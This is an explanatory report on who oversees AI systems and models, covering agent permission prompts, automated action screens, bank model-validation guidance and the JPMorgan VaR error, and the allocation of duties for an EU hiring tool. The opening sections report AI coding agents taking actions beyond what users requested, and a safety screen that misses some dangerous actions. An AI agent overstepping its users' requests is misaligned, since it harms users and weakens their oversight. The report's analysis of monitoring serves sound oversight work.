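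Fewer approval requests will not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no professional software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some were asked about every action, while others first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. They mostly chose "ask" and then approved the unwanted actions when asked. Eighteen requests are too few to reproduce the fatigue of a working day, and developers might choose better rules.

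The time saved has to go into better information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive data without scrutiny. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that approval requests make clear whether an action can be undone, and that tools not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. A useful deletion request would specify the data, whether a backup exists and why the task requires the deletion.

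An engineer who approves only an agent's irreversible actions has to catch its other mistakes later. If the agent enters the wrong tax rate in billing software, the change is reversible, but customers will pay the wrong amount until somebody notices. The engineer still needs to review the finished code, and she has more attention for this because she no longer approves every file search.

### When software checks first

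Companies can also use software to control which actions go ahead. A sandbox confines the agent to an area where its mistakes can do little damage. An automated screen checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic made such a screen the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In the experiment with paid testers, this screen blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%.

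At that rate, about one of the ten dangerous actions in the engineer's week would get through, compared with nine when she reviewed everything herself. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the screen missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would be less than one a day for this engineer.

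Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the screen. This evidence is less convincing than the experiment because people chose their mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

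A screen also changes who can be held responsible for a mistake. An engineer who never saw an action lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, so it would be unfair to blame her for failing to stop it. She can still be held responsible for the task she set and the permissions she gave the agent. The supplier should be responsible for whether the screen works as described, and the organisation using it for deciding where to rely on it.

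That last decision needs an accountable owner, such as the head of engineering, who records which systems agents may change under the screen alone and what rate of misses the organisation will tolerate. A supplier's default is no substitute, because it does not require anyone at the customer to decide whether to accept the risk. Anthropic initially left the screen optional for large business customers so that their administrators could review the change, which at least gave them a chance to decide.

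The owner also needs to know which dangerous actions the screen misses, and a list of blocked actions leaves those out. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. The engineer's agent takes 1,000 actions a week that once needed approval, and the screen misses about one dangerous action among them. Even with a complete log, a random sample of 100 would usually not include it. Checking the 50 or so irreversible actions would take half the work and be far more likely to find it. The harm would already be done, but the owner could restrict the agent's access before it happens again.

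## How banks review their models

A head of engineering who decides how many dangerous actions to tolerate may have no colleague with the standing to dispute the number. American bank supervisors have long wanted someone at each bank to have that standing over its statistical models. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out their expectations in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It covered any method that uses statistical, economic or similar theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as a credit score or a forecast of trading losses.

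The supervisors worried that a model could be wrong, or that people could use a sound model for a purpose it does not suit. The second can happen even if nobody decides to change how the model is used, for example when customers start to behave differently from the people whose records the developers used to build it.

### Owner, developer, validator and auditor

Under SR 11-7, each model has an owner, usually in the business unit that uses it, who is accountable for its use and performance. CIMCON's *What is SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management?*, a software vendor's guide, quotes some of the owner's duties: making sure models have been validated and approved, promptly identifying new or changed models, and giving validators the information they need. The developer builds and tests the model and documents its weaknesses. The validator then examines the model, and generally should not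 have helped build it, use it, or have a stake in whether it is found valid. The bank keeps an inventory of its models to make sure all of them are reviewed. Internal audit, the third line of defense, checks this process without validating the models again.

Validators look at whether the design makes sense, whether the model is working as intended in daily use, and how its predictions compare with what happened. Back-testing is one way to make that last comparison, using data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If validators find serious faults, the bank should keep the model out of use or allow it only under tight limits until the faults are fixed. The supervisors also expected banks to review every model at least once a year.

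They also wanted banks to track overrides and their results. If staff consistently improve on the model by overriding it, the model probably needs rebuilding.

### What makes a challenge effective

The central idea of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

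Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and the bank rewards them for good criticism. Complaints from the model's users are useful but biased, because people seldom object to an error that makes their results look better. Competence means understanding both the mathematics and the business that uses the model. Influence comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers. The supervisors suggested judging influence by whether validators' findings had led the bank to change its models or how it used them.

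These supports resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Incentives affect a validator's intentions, competence helps them understand the situation, and influence gives them the power to change it. Self-control, another of the conditions, has no obvious counterpart among the supports, perhaps because a validator can study one model for weeks and does not have to stay alert through a stream of cases.

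### JPMorgan halves its measured risk

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, made the trades. The bank's own task force reported on the loss in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did so that March. Both reports examined a conventional statistical model that contained no AI. It estimated value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in 20.

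In January 2012, the office's VaR pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. According to the Senate report, the chief executive and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140 million. The office was preparing to replace its VaR model, which the traders thought overstated their risk. When it switched to the new model at the end of the month, its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million without a matching cut in its positions.

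The new model's developer had never built a VaR model before, and the bank did not give him the support he had asked for. The model ran on Excel spreadsheets, with staff copying data from one to another by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old rate (r₀) and the new rate (r₁), but it divided the change by their sum:

intended: (r₁ − r₀) / [(r₁ + r₀)/2]

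actual: (r₁ − r₀) / (r₁ + r₀).

If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet should have given about 9.5%, but it gave 4.8%. The error halved every movement it affected, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The task force concluded that this had probably lowered the VaR, but could not tell by how much.

JPMorgan had an independent unit, the Model Review Group, to catch such errors. The investment office pressed it for a quick approval. The task force found some evidence that the group hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook flaws. The group required only limited back-testing. It did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, assuming that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. The reviewers noticed that the manual spreadsheets were prone to error. They approved the model with a plan for the office to automate the process,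 but the office kept using the spreadsheets and nobody enforced the plan.

All three supports of effective challenge were therefore weak. The people pressing for approval had an incentive to get a lower number. The model was not developed competently, and the reviewers did not make the comparison that would have tested their theory. The reviewers' lack of influence seems to have been the most serious weakness, because they identified the spreadsheet problem and objected, but nothing changed. SR 11-7, then less than a year old, warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk and recommended testing a revised model alongside the original.

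In May, the bank went back to the old model and raised its figure for the office's average VaR in the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. With a correct figure, the bank might have had to debate the trades earlier, which roughly tripled in size between January and March. But it might also have changed little, since Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of the year, and the bank's leaders had responded to the January breach by raising the limit.

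### The 2026 replacement

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies kept effective challenge, which now requires expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

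The new version is less demanding. It drops the annual review and the passage on overrides. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies also accept that a bank may sometimes need to use a model before validation is complete, for example because of "an urgent business need", and they recommend limits or closer monitoring when this happens. JPMorgan's traders could have described their position in January 2012 as an urgent business need, so a bank that relies on this exception should let someone outside the business unit decide what counts as urgent.

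Another change is that the definition of a model now excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model because it applied statistical theory, but a bank could wrongly conclude that the spreadsheets used with a model need no checking.

The 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it applies to other AI models, such as machine-learning credit scores. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems under their existing risk management. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. That criticism is fair, although detailed rules for such fast-changing technology could soon be out of date.

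The OCC filled part of the gap in November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its bank examiners. The title is the US government's new term for all AI, not just systems more capable than people. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. It directs examiners to focus on the consequences of a failure rather than on technical sophistication. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

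According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC also says that a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system does, and that clicking a button may not count as meaningful oversight. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, adds that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with a new prompt or a vendor update.

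Supervisors were asking about these systems before the framework appeared. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, and to say whether they had "kill switches". The article's unnamed sources said the examiners were gathering information, not restricting particular uses.

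### Restricting a credit score

Suppose a bank's technical lead proposes a machine-learning model that would automatically approve a $10,000 personal loan for anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 6%. The validator tests the model on 20,000 past loans that it would have approved and that its developers did not use.

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
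| Existing customers | 18,000 | 540 (3.0%) | 522 (2.9%) |
| New customers with short credit histories | 2,000 | 80 (4.0%) | 140 (7.0%) |
| All | 20,000 | 620 (3.1%) | 662 (3.3%) |

The overall difference is small enough to be chance, but the difference for new customers is almost seven standard deviations, which is too large to be chance. The validator reports that the model works for existing customers but badly underestimates the risk of lending to new ones. She adds that the test leaves out everyone the bank rejected in the past.

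The model's owner, the head of personal lending, objects that attracting new customers was the purpose of the project. The bank earns $500 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $6,000 on a default. At a 7% default rate, it still makes an average of $45 per loan:

0.93 × $500 − 0.07 × $6,000 = $45.

This is a reasonable point, and a validator should take it into account. But the bank would earn $240 per loan at the model's predicted default rate of 4%, and would start losing money at about 7.7%. The past loans may also come from good economic years. If defaults reached 10%, the bank would lose $150 per loan, or $300,000 on 2,000 loans. Turning all these customers away would cost the bank about $90,000 in expected profit.

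The chief risk officer therefore approves the model for existing customers only. New applicants go to a loan officer, who can ask about their job or recent move. The owner signs a risk acceptance for the approved use. The technical lead has six months to improve the model for new customers, and the validator will test the revised version on fresh data.

The bank should build this restriction into the software, so that the model cannot approve a new customer automatically. If the technical lead misses the deadline, the restriction stays in place, which gives the business unit a reason to finish the work. At JPMorgan, the model stayed in use while the work on its spreadsheets remained undone, so the investment office faced no consequence for the delay. Internal audit can later sample approved loans to check that the model did not approve any new customers automatically.

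A language model that read applications and made the decisions would fall outside the April guidance. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put "real-time credit decisioning" in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Examiners may also consider whether the bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for the notice it must send a rejected applicant. A validator would have to submit the same application several times to see whether the answer changed, and repeat the tests after each update. The bank also now has less official guidance on ordinary credit scores, because *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the April changes, withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on them.

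### Britain's named senior managers

In the credit example, several people take part in the decision, and each could later blame the others. Britain tries to prevent this through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. Regulators approve people for the most senior jobs, and each person has a written statement of responsibilities. If a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but they must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

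No senior manager role exists specifically for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, said in 2024 that technology generally falls under a bank's chief of operations and overall risk controls under its chief risk officer. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, goes further on models. Since May 2024, it has expected banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital requirements to make a senior manager responsible for overall model risk management, including for AI models.

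A case that did not involve AI gives some idea of what "reasonable steps" means. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had relied on the main supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them enough. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that its AI works could face the same criticism.

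It is less clear how much checking is enough for AI. In 2025, the FCA said it did not plan special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the senior managers regime. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' wait-and-see approach and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the assurance it expects from senior managers. Supervisors have also started to consider the damage AI could do to the financial system. In October 2026, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* reported that the Bank of England was pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

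Naming a manager mainly strengthens incentives. The manager then has a personal reason to ask whether a validator's conditions were met, and enough rank to insist on it. Being named does not make the manager more competent, and a nervous one may respond by collecting signatures from subordinates. The regime is fairer than blaming whoever is in charge, because regulators have to consider what the manager could reasonably have done.

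### Paperwork, vendors and shared ownership

Critics say validation turns into paperwork, and the JPMorgan case partly supports them because the approval process recorded the spreadsheet problem without fixing it. The American supervisors based both versions of their guidance on experience and gave no figures for how many errors validation catches, so its average benefit is unknown. A bank can at least count how many models its validators have restricted or changed, and how many of the conditions they set are overdue. The first count is ambiguous because good developers give validators little to correct, but a long list of overdue conditions is hard to excuse. The bank could also test its validators by planting errors, such as a wrong denominator.

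Dropping the annual review removes some routine work and may free validators for the models that matter most. It also removes a fixed date on which someone has to look at a model everyone has forgotten. A bank that gives up annual reviews should instead define events that trigger a review, such as a rise in defaults or a new group of customers.

Validators often cannot inspect a vendor's model. The supervisors acknowledge in the 2026 guidance that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods, but they still expect banks to monitor how well the model performs. A validator can do much of this without the code. The test on 20,000 loans needs only the model's predictions and the bank's records. But she cannot fully examine the design or tell whether the vendor has changed the model since she tested it. MASAI's software raised the same problem, because a new version sorted cancers differently.

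Banks can address unannounced changes to a vendor's model largely through the contract. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends that banks consider terms covering notice of material changes, audit rights and liability for harm. A large bank may be able to insist on these, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms or go without the product. The small bank can still run a fixed set of old applications through the system every week, which would reveal many unannounced changes. If even its own tests don't provide enough evidence, it should limit the model to decisions that staff can easily reverse.

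Validators can also become too close to the people they check. A validator who spends months helping developers repair a model may end up approving what she sees as partly her own work. JPMorgan's task force found a related weakness among the investment office's own risk managers, who did not feel able to ask hard questions or criticise the trading strategy. The Federal Reserve and OCC said in 2011 that separate reporting lines help but that banks should judge independence by actions and outcomes. This is sensible, because a validator who never speaks to developers will understand less about the model.

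A bank can let validators talk with developers and still keep the validators' judgment of the model independent. The validator can describe the fault and the test that a repaired model must pass, and leave the repair to the developers. If the validator suggests a solution, a colleague who had no part in it should review the result. A small bank with only one person qualified to do this work would need to pay an outside reviewer for the models that could do the most damage.

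## One hiring tool and the compliance functions around it

Banks have had fifteen years of official guidance on who may challenge a model, but most employers that buy an AI tool have no model validators. Their privacy, security, legal and procurement staff each check part of the tool.

A hypothetical logistics company, privately owned and based in the EU, receives 12,000 job applications a year. It buys a tool that scores each application and ranks it against others for the same job. The top quarter, 3,000 applications, go to hiring managers. The tool marks the other 9,000 for rejection, and a recruiter confirms or reverses each rejection.

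Seven functions each have something to decide about this tool.

| Function | What it must decide |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Which applicant data the company may lawfully use, and when to delete it |
| Security | Who can open applications and scores, and how the vendor may connect to the system |
| Employment law | What to tell applicants and workers' representatives, and which grounds for rejection are lawful |
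| Equality | Which groups to compare, and how large a difference calls for an investigation |
| Procurement | What documents, test access and notice of updates to demand from the vendor |
| Risk | How many wrong rejections the company will tolerate |
| Technical lead | How to configure the tool, and whether to install an update |

None of these people runs recruitment. The head of recruitment wanted the tool and will use it every day, but could easily take the seven approvals as a decision that the tool is fit for use.

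### What the AI Act requires of the vendor and the employer

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. According to Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, the Commission considers a tool that ranks job applications high-risk even if an HR manager signs off on the final hire. The guidelines are only a draft, but a company would be unwise to plan on the Commission changing its position.

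The vendor is the tool's provider and the logistics company is its deployer. Under Article 14, the vendor must enable the people who oversee the tool to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its scores and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a score, decide not to use the tool in a particular case, and stop it safely. The vendor can build these safeguards into the software or specify measures for the logistics company to carry out.

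Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the employer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For a recruiter at the logistics company, competence would mean knowing what a warehouse or driving job needs. Training would cover the tool's known weaknesses and include practice on bad rankings. Authority would mean she can put a rejected candidate back on the list without asking the hiring manager. Support would include enough time to read the application and somebody to ask about an odd score.

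These requirements come close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, but they leave out the overseer's motives. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly may be competent, trained, authorised and supported, and still have a reason not to change the ranking.

The employer also has to monitor the tool and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using the tool, and tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using it in the workplace. The second duty matters when existing staff apply for a promotion. If the employer has reason to think the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the vendor or distributor and the authorities. Article 26 doesn't specify which employee should act, so the company has to decide.

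### A later date and an exemption for older tools

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

The high-risk rules will apply to a tool lawfully put on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly from then on. The exemption depends on when the vendor sold the first unit of that type and model, so a company could buy an old design in 2028 and the exemption would still cover it. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030, but systems for private employers have none.

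A vendor's update could therefore impose new legal duties on the logistics company at once. The technical lead would see the update but might not recognise its legal effect, and the employment lawyer who could explain that effect might never hear of the update. The safest course is to organise oversight as if Article 26 already applied. Data protection, employment and equality law apply to the tool in any case.

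The July amendments also softened the general duty to train staff. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. The recruiters assigned to oversee the tool will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires. An hour's online course for all employees might satisfy the general duty but leave those recruiters unprepared.

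### One impact assessment, and when a second is due

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before a company processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. One of its examples is systematic, extensive and automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions that significantly affect them. A tool that ranks 12,000 job applicants fits this example well, so the company should finish the assessment before the tool processes any real applications. Software that only removed duplicate applications would probably not need an assessment.

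The assessment describes the processing, asks whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. The company must seek its data protection officer's advice. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the company will also have to use the vendor's information about the tool in the assessment, so privacy staff can't rely on marketing material alone.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a separate fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private logistics company that uses a high-risk tool for ordinary hiring does not have to do one, but a public hospital using the same tool would.

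Under the July amendments, an organisation that has to do both assessments may avoid some repetition by including or referring to parts of the data protection assessment in the fundamental rights one.

The logistics company saves work by doing only one assessment, but that assessment could miss something. Privacy staff are used to asking whether the company needs a piece of data and who can see it. They may give less thought to whether the tool gives women lower scores because of employment gaps from maternity leave. Data protection assessments should cover risks like this, and the simplest way to make sure they do is to have the equality lead write that part.

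### Proving that a recruiter relied too much on the tool

Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act obliges the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, even though the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, training and the working environment. For example, the logistics company's vendor can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop the company from giving a recruiter 300 applications to finish in one morning.

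They think Article 26 plausibly gives employers a matching duty, because the competence and training overseers need should depend on what Article 14 expects of them. This is a sensible reading, but an employer could dispute it because Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

The duty to enable awareness would be hard to enforce even if everyone agreed on who had it. Awareness is a state of mind, and it is rarely possible to tell from one bad rejection whether automation bias caused it, because a recruiter might have made the same mistake unaided. Re-creating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert witnesses, who could examine what the company told its reviewers and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. The case would be harder to prove if the company kept no such records, so in practice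 the duty to keep logs matters more than the duty to enable awareness.

It can also be hard to know what the right decision was. In one example, a vendor treats a tool as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool selects four men and three women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the tool fails the test. But the difference is a single candidate, so the overseer or a supervisor might reasonably conclude that the selection was fair.

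With more applicants, the same rule can err in the other direction. Suppose half of the logistics company's 12,000 applicants are women, and the tool puts forward 1,350 women and 1,650 men. The women's rate is 22.5% and the men's is 27.5%, a ratio of about 82%, so the tool passes. But with this many applicants, the gap is about six standard errors, far too large to be chance. It may have an innocent explanation, such as men applying for jobs with more vacancies. The equality lead should find out, even though the tool meets the vendor's threshold.

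A vendor anxious to comply with the duty might overcorrect and design its tool to encourage doubt. Recruiters would then overturn more correct rankings, which would harm both the employer and the applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias.

### A Spanish test for overseers

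In a guide to human oversight, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), recommends that vendors build a "forced error" mode into their tools so that the employer can test its reviewers with planted errors, before launch and again in training, away from real cases. The guide is not binding and predates the July amendments, but planted errors test an overseer much better than having her sign a statement that she has read about automation bias.

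Suppose each of the company's four recruiters reviews 60 test applications, 20 of which the tool has wrongly marked for rejection. If one recruiter catches 12 of the 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which is too wide a range to judge her by. If the four together catch 48 of 80, the range narrows to about 48% to 71%, and the company can judge whether its review is useful. As with radiologists' test sets, the result will probably overstate how well the recruiters do in practice.

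AESIA also wants the system to record both its proposal and the person's final decision, and to include a mechanism for switching it off immediately. The agency recommends a governance structure that includes business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. For high-risk uses, it generally prefers that a person validate each action, even when there are many, which would be expensive for a company with 9,000 rejections a year.

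### Where the functions repeat, contradict or miss each other

Privacy, security, procurement and risk staff all need to know what data the vendor holds, where it holds it and who can see it. If each sends a separate questionnaire, the vendor answers the same questions four times. The larger danger is that its answers conflict. The vendor might tell privacy staff that it deletes applications after 90 days and tell the equality lead that it can test for bias on last year's applications. Each answer looks satisfactory on its own, so the contradiction is easy to miss unless somebody compares them.

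Privacy and equality staff can also want opposite things. The equality lead needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, while privacy staff will usually prefer that the company never collect that information. The July amendments help settle this dispute. A deployer of a high-risk system may now exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias that is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or similar harm. It may do so only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.

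To test for bias with sensitive data, the company must limit access to the data, use protections such as pseudonyms, record why it needed the data, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. It may not pass the data to other parties, so if the equality lead finds a problem, she can describe the pattern to the vendor but cannot send it the applicants' ethnicity. The law permits this testing but does not require it. A privacy team could refuse without breaking this rule, but then the company would not find out whether its tool discriminates by ethnicity. Comparing men and women is easier because the GDPR does not treat gender as sensitive data in this sense.

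Staff have a similar argument about how long to keep records. Privacy staff want to delete rejected applications quickly, the AI Act will require logs to be kept for at least six months, and the employment lawyer wants to keep whatever the company would need to answer a discrimination claim, for which the time limit varies between countries. The company can keep the score, the recruiter's decision and the reason for longer than the full application, but somebody has to decide how long to keep each.

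Gaps are harder to find because nobody complains about them. The most important gap at the logistics company is responsibility for the cut-off. The vendor supplies a ranking, and somebody in recruitment sets the tool to put forward the top quarter. This setting means that 9,000 people a year face rejection, yet it is not obviously a privacy, security or legal question. The technical lead may see it as a business choice, and the head of recruitment may think it came with the software.

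Branding is a less obvious gap. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) points out that an organisation that puts its own name and trade mark on another provider's high-risk system can become a provider itself. If the marketing team renames the tool after the company for the careers page, the company could take on the vendor's much heavier duties, including those on design and technical documentation. The original vendor would then have to cooperate and share information about the tool's limits, unless it had clearly ruled out such use of its system. Procurement staff can prevent this shift in duties with a line in the contract and a message to marketing.

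### Why the data protection officer cannot own the tool

Many companies would solve these problems by giving responsibility for AI to whoever already handles privacy, but if that person is the data protection officer, the company will probably break the law. The GDPR requires some organisations to appoint this officer, who advises on data protection and monitors whether the organisation complies. Under Article 38, the officer must report directly to the highest level of management, may not take instructions on how to do the job, and may not be dismissed or penalised for doing it. The officer can have other duties only if they do not create a conflict of interests.

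In the X-FAB Dresden case in February 2023, the EU Court of Justice explained what counts as a conflict of interest. The German company had dismissed its data protection officer, who also chaired the works council, the body that represents employees. The court held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties involve determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data, but it left national courts to decide each case on its facts. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with being the data protection officer.

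A data protection officer who owned a hiring tool would have a much clearer conflict of interest. The tool's owner decides whether the company ranks applicants by software, what information the tool uses and where the cut-off lies. These are decisions about why and how the company processes personal data. An officer who made them would have to give independent advice on the impact assessment for their own project.

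A data protection officer can still have a conflict of interest when their other job is a control function. In April 2020, the Belgian data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed the compliance, risk management and audit departments. The company argued that the officer only advised in those roles. The authority found that the head of a department is responsible for how it processes personal data, so the officer could not oversee that processing independently. The same conflict could arise if the officer headed an "AI governance" department that keeps its own files on staff and applicants.

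The GDPR still requires the company to involve the data protection officer, properly and in good time, in everything that concerns personal data, including the hiring tool. The officer can read the plans, criticise the impact assessment and take an objection to the board. If the company wants somebody from the privacy field to run AI governance, it can appoint a privacy manager who is not the data protection officer. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case reported in 2026 that negotiations were continuing, so the current rules still apply.

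### Four ways to organise the work

Surveys suggest that companies have not settled on one arrangement. McKinsey's *The state of AI*, published in March 2025, found that 28% of respondents at organisations that use AI said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% said the board was. Respondents reported two responsible leaders on average. In a 2024 survey by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 69% of chief privacy officers said they had also taken on AI governance. Both surveys are about two years old, and they record who is formally responsible but don't measure whether the arrangement works. They do suggest that shared responsibility is common, and that the problem with data protection officers arises in practice wherever the chief privacy officer also has that job.

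There is little evidence that compares arrangements directly, so it helps to work through the same dispute under each one. In this dispute, the equality lead wants to collect data on ethnicity, and the privacy team objects.

With a single intake form, the vendor and the head of recruitment would answer every question once, and all seven functions would read the same answers. This would remove most of the duplicated work and expose contradictory answers. The form would also record the dispute over ethnicity data but could not settle it.

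With a lead function, one team coordinates the others and makes the final recommendation. This is quick, and outsiders know whom to call, but the result depends heavily on which team leads. If privacy leads, the company will probably not collect the data, while under HR it may collect too much, or put off the question because the vacancies are urgent.

A committee brings the two sides together, and a member may suggest a compromise, such as testing on volunteers' data. US federal agencies use governance boards for this purpose. But if the committee meets monthly, each postponement lets another 750 rejections go through. If the tool later proves discriminatory, each member can say that the whole group decided.

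The last arrangement has one accountable owner and gives others specified vetoes. The owner hears both sides and decides within days. The head of privacy can block the plan as unlawful, but not because it makes her uncomfortable. This seems the best of the four arrangements for a company of this size, provided the company also uses the intake form. Its weakness is that the owner will probably come from HR and want the tool to succeed. The vetoes limit this risk, but granting too many would recreate the committee.

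Each veto should therefore have a stated ground, and whoever uses it should give written reasons and say what would remove the objection. The data protection officer should not have a veto, because approving or rejecting the design could draw the officer into deciding how the company processes data. If the owner rejects the officer's advice, the owner should record why, and the officer can go to the board.

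### Who decides, and by when

At the fictional company, Marta Nowak, the HR director, is the accountable owner, and Jonas Weber, the technical lead, is the person who can suspend the tool. Deadlines are counted in working days from when someone objects in writing.

| Decision | Owner | Who can block it | Deadline, then who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool for a type of job | Marta Nowak, HR director | Head of privacy, if unlawful; head of security, if a serious weakness is open | 10 days, chief executive |
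| Set the cut-off and the time per review | Head of recruitment | Risk manager, if errors exceed the limit | 5 days, Nowak |
| Set the limit on wrong rejections | Risk manager | Nobody | 10 days, chief executive |
| Choose data and retention periods | Head of privacy | Nobody | 5 days, general counsel |
| Investigate a difference between groups | Equality lead | Nobody | 2 days, Nowak |
| Word the notices to applicants and staff | Employment lawyer | Nobody | 5 days, general counsel |
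| Grant access to applications and scores | Head of security | Head of privacy, if unlawful | 5 days, general counsel |
| Agree the vendor's contract | Head of procurement | Head of security, if the vendor's access is unsafe | 10 days, chief executive |
| Install an update | Jonas Weber, technical lead | Equality lead, until retested | 5 days, Nowak |
| Suspend the tool | Jonas Weber, or his named deputy | Nobody | Immediate |
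| Report a suspected danger to the vendor and authorities | General counsel | Nobody | 1 day, chief executive |
| Restart the tool | Marta Nowak | Risk manager, until the cause is fixed | 5 days, chief executive |

A deadline works only if the table's users know what happens while they wait. Until somebody settles an objection, the company should not start a new use, install the disputed update or restart a suspended tool. Otherwise, the person who wants to go ahead could do so simply by delaying a reply. A veto on the ground of illegality also has to remain in force when the dispute is escalated, because the chief executive can get a second legal opinion but can't make an unlawful use lawful.

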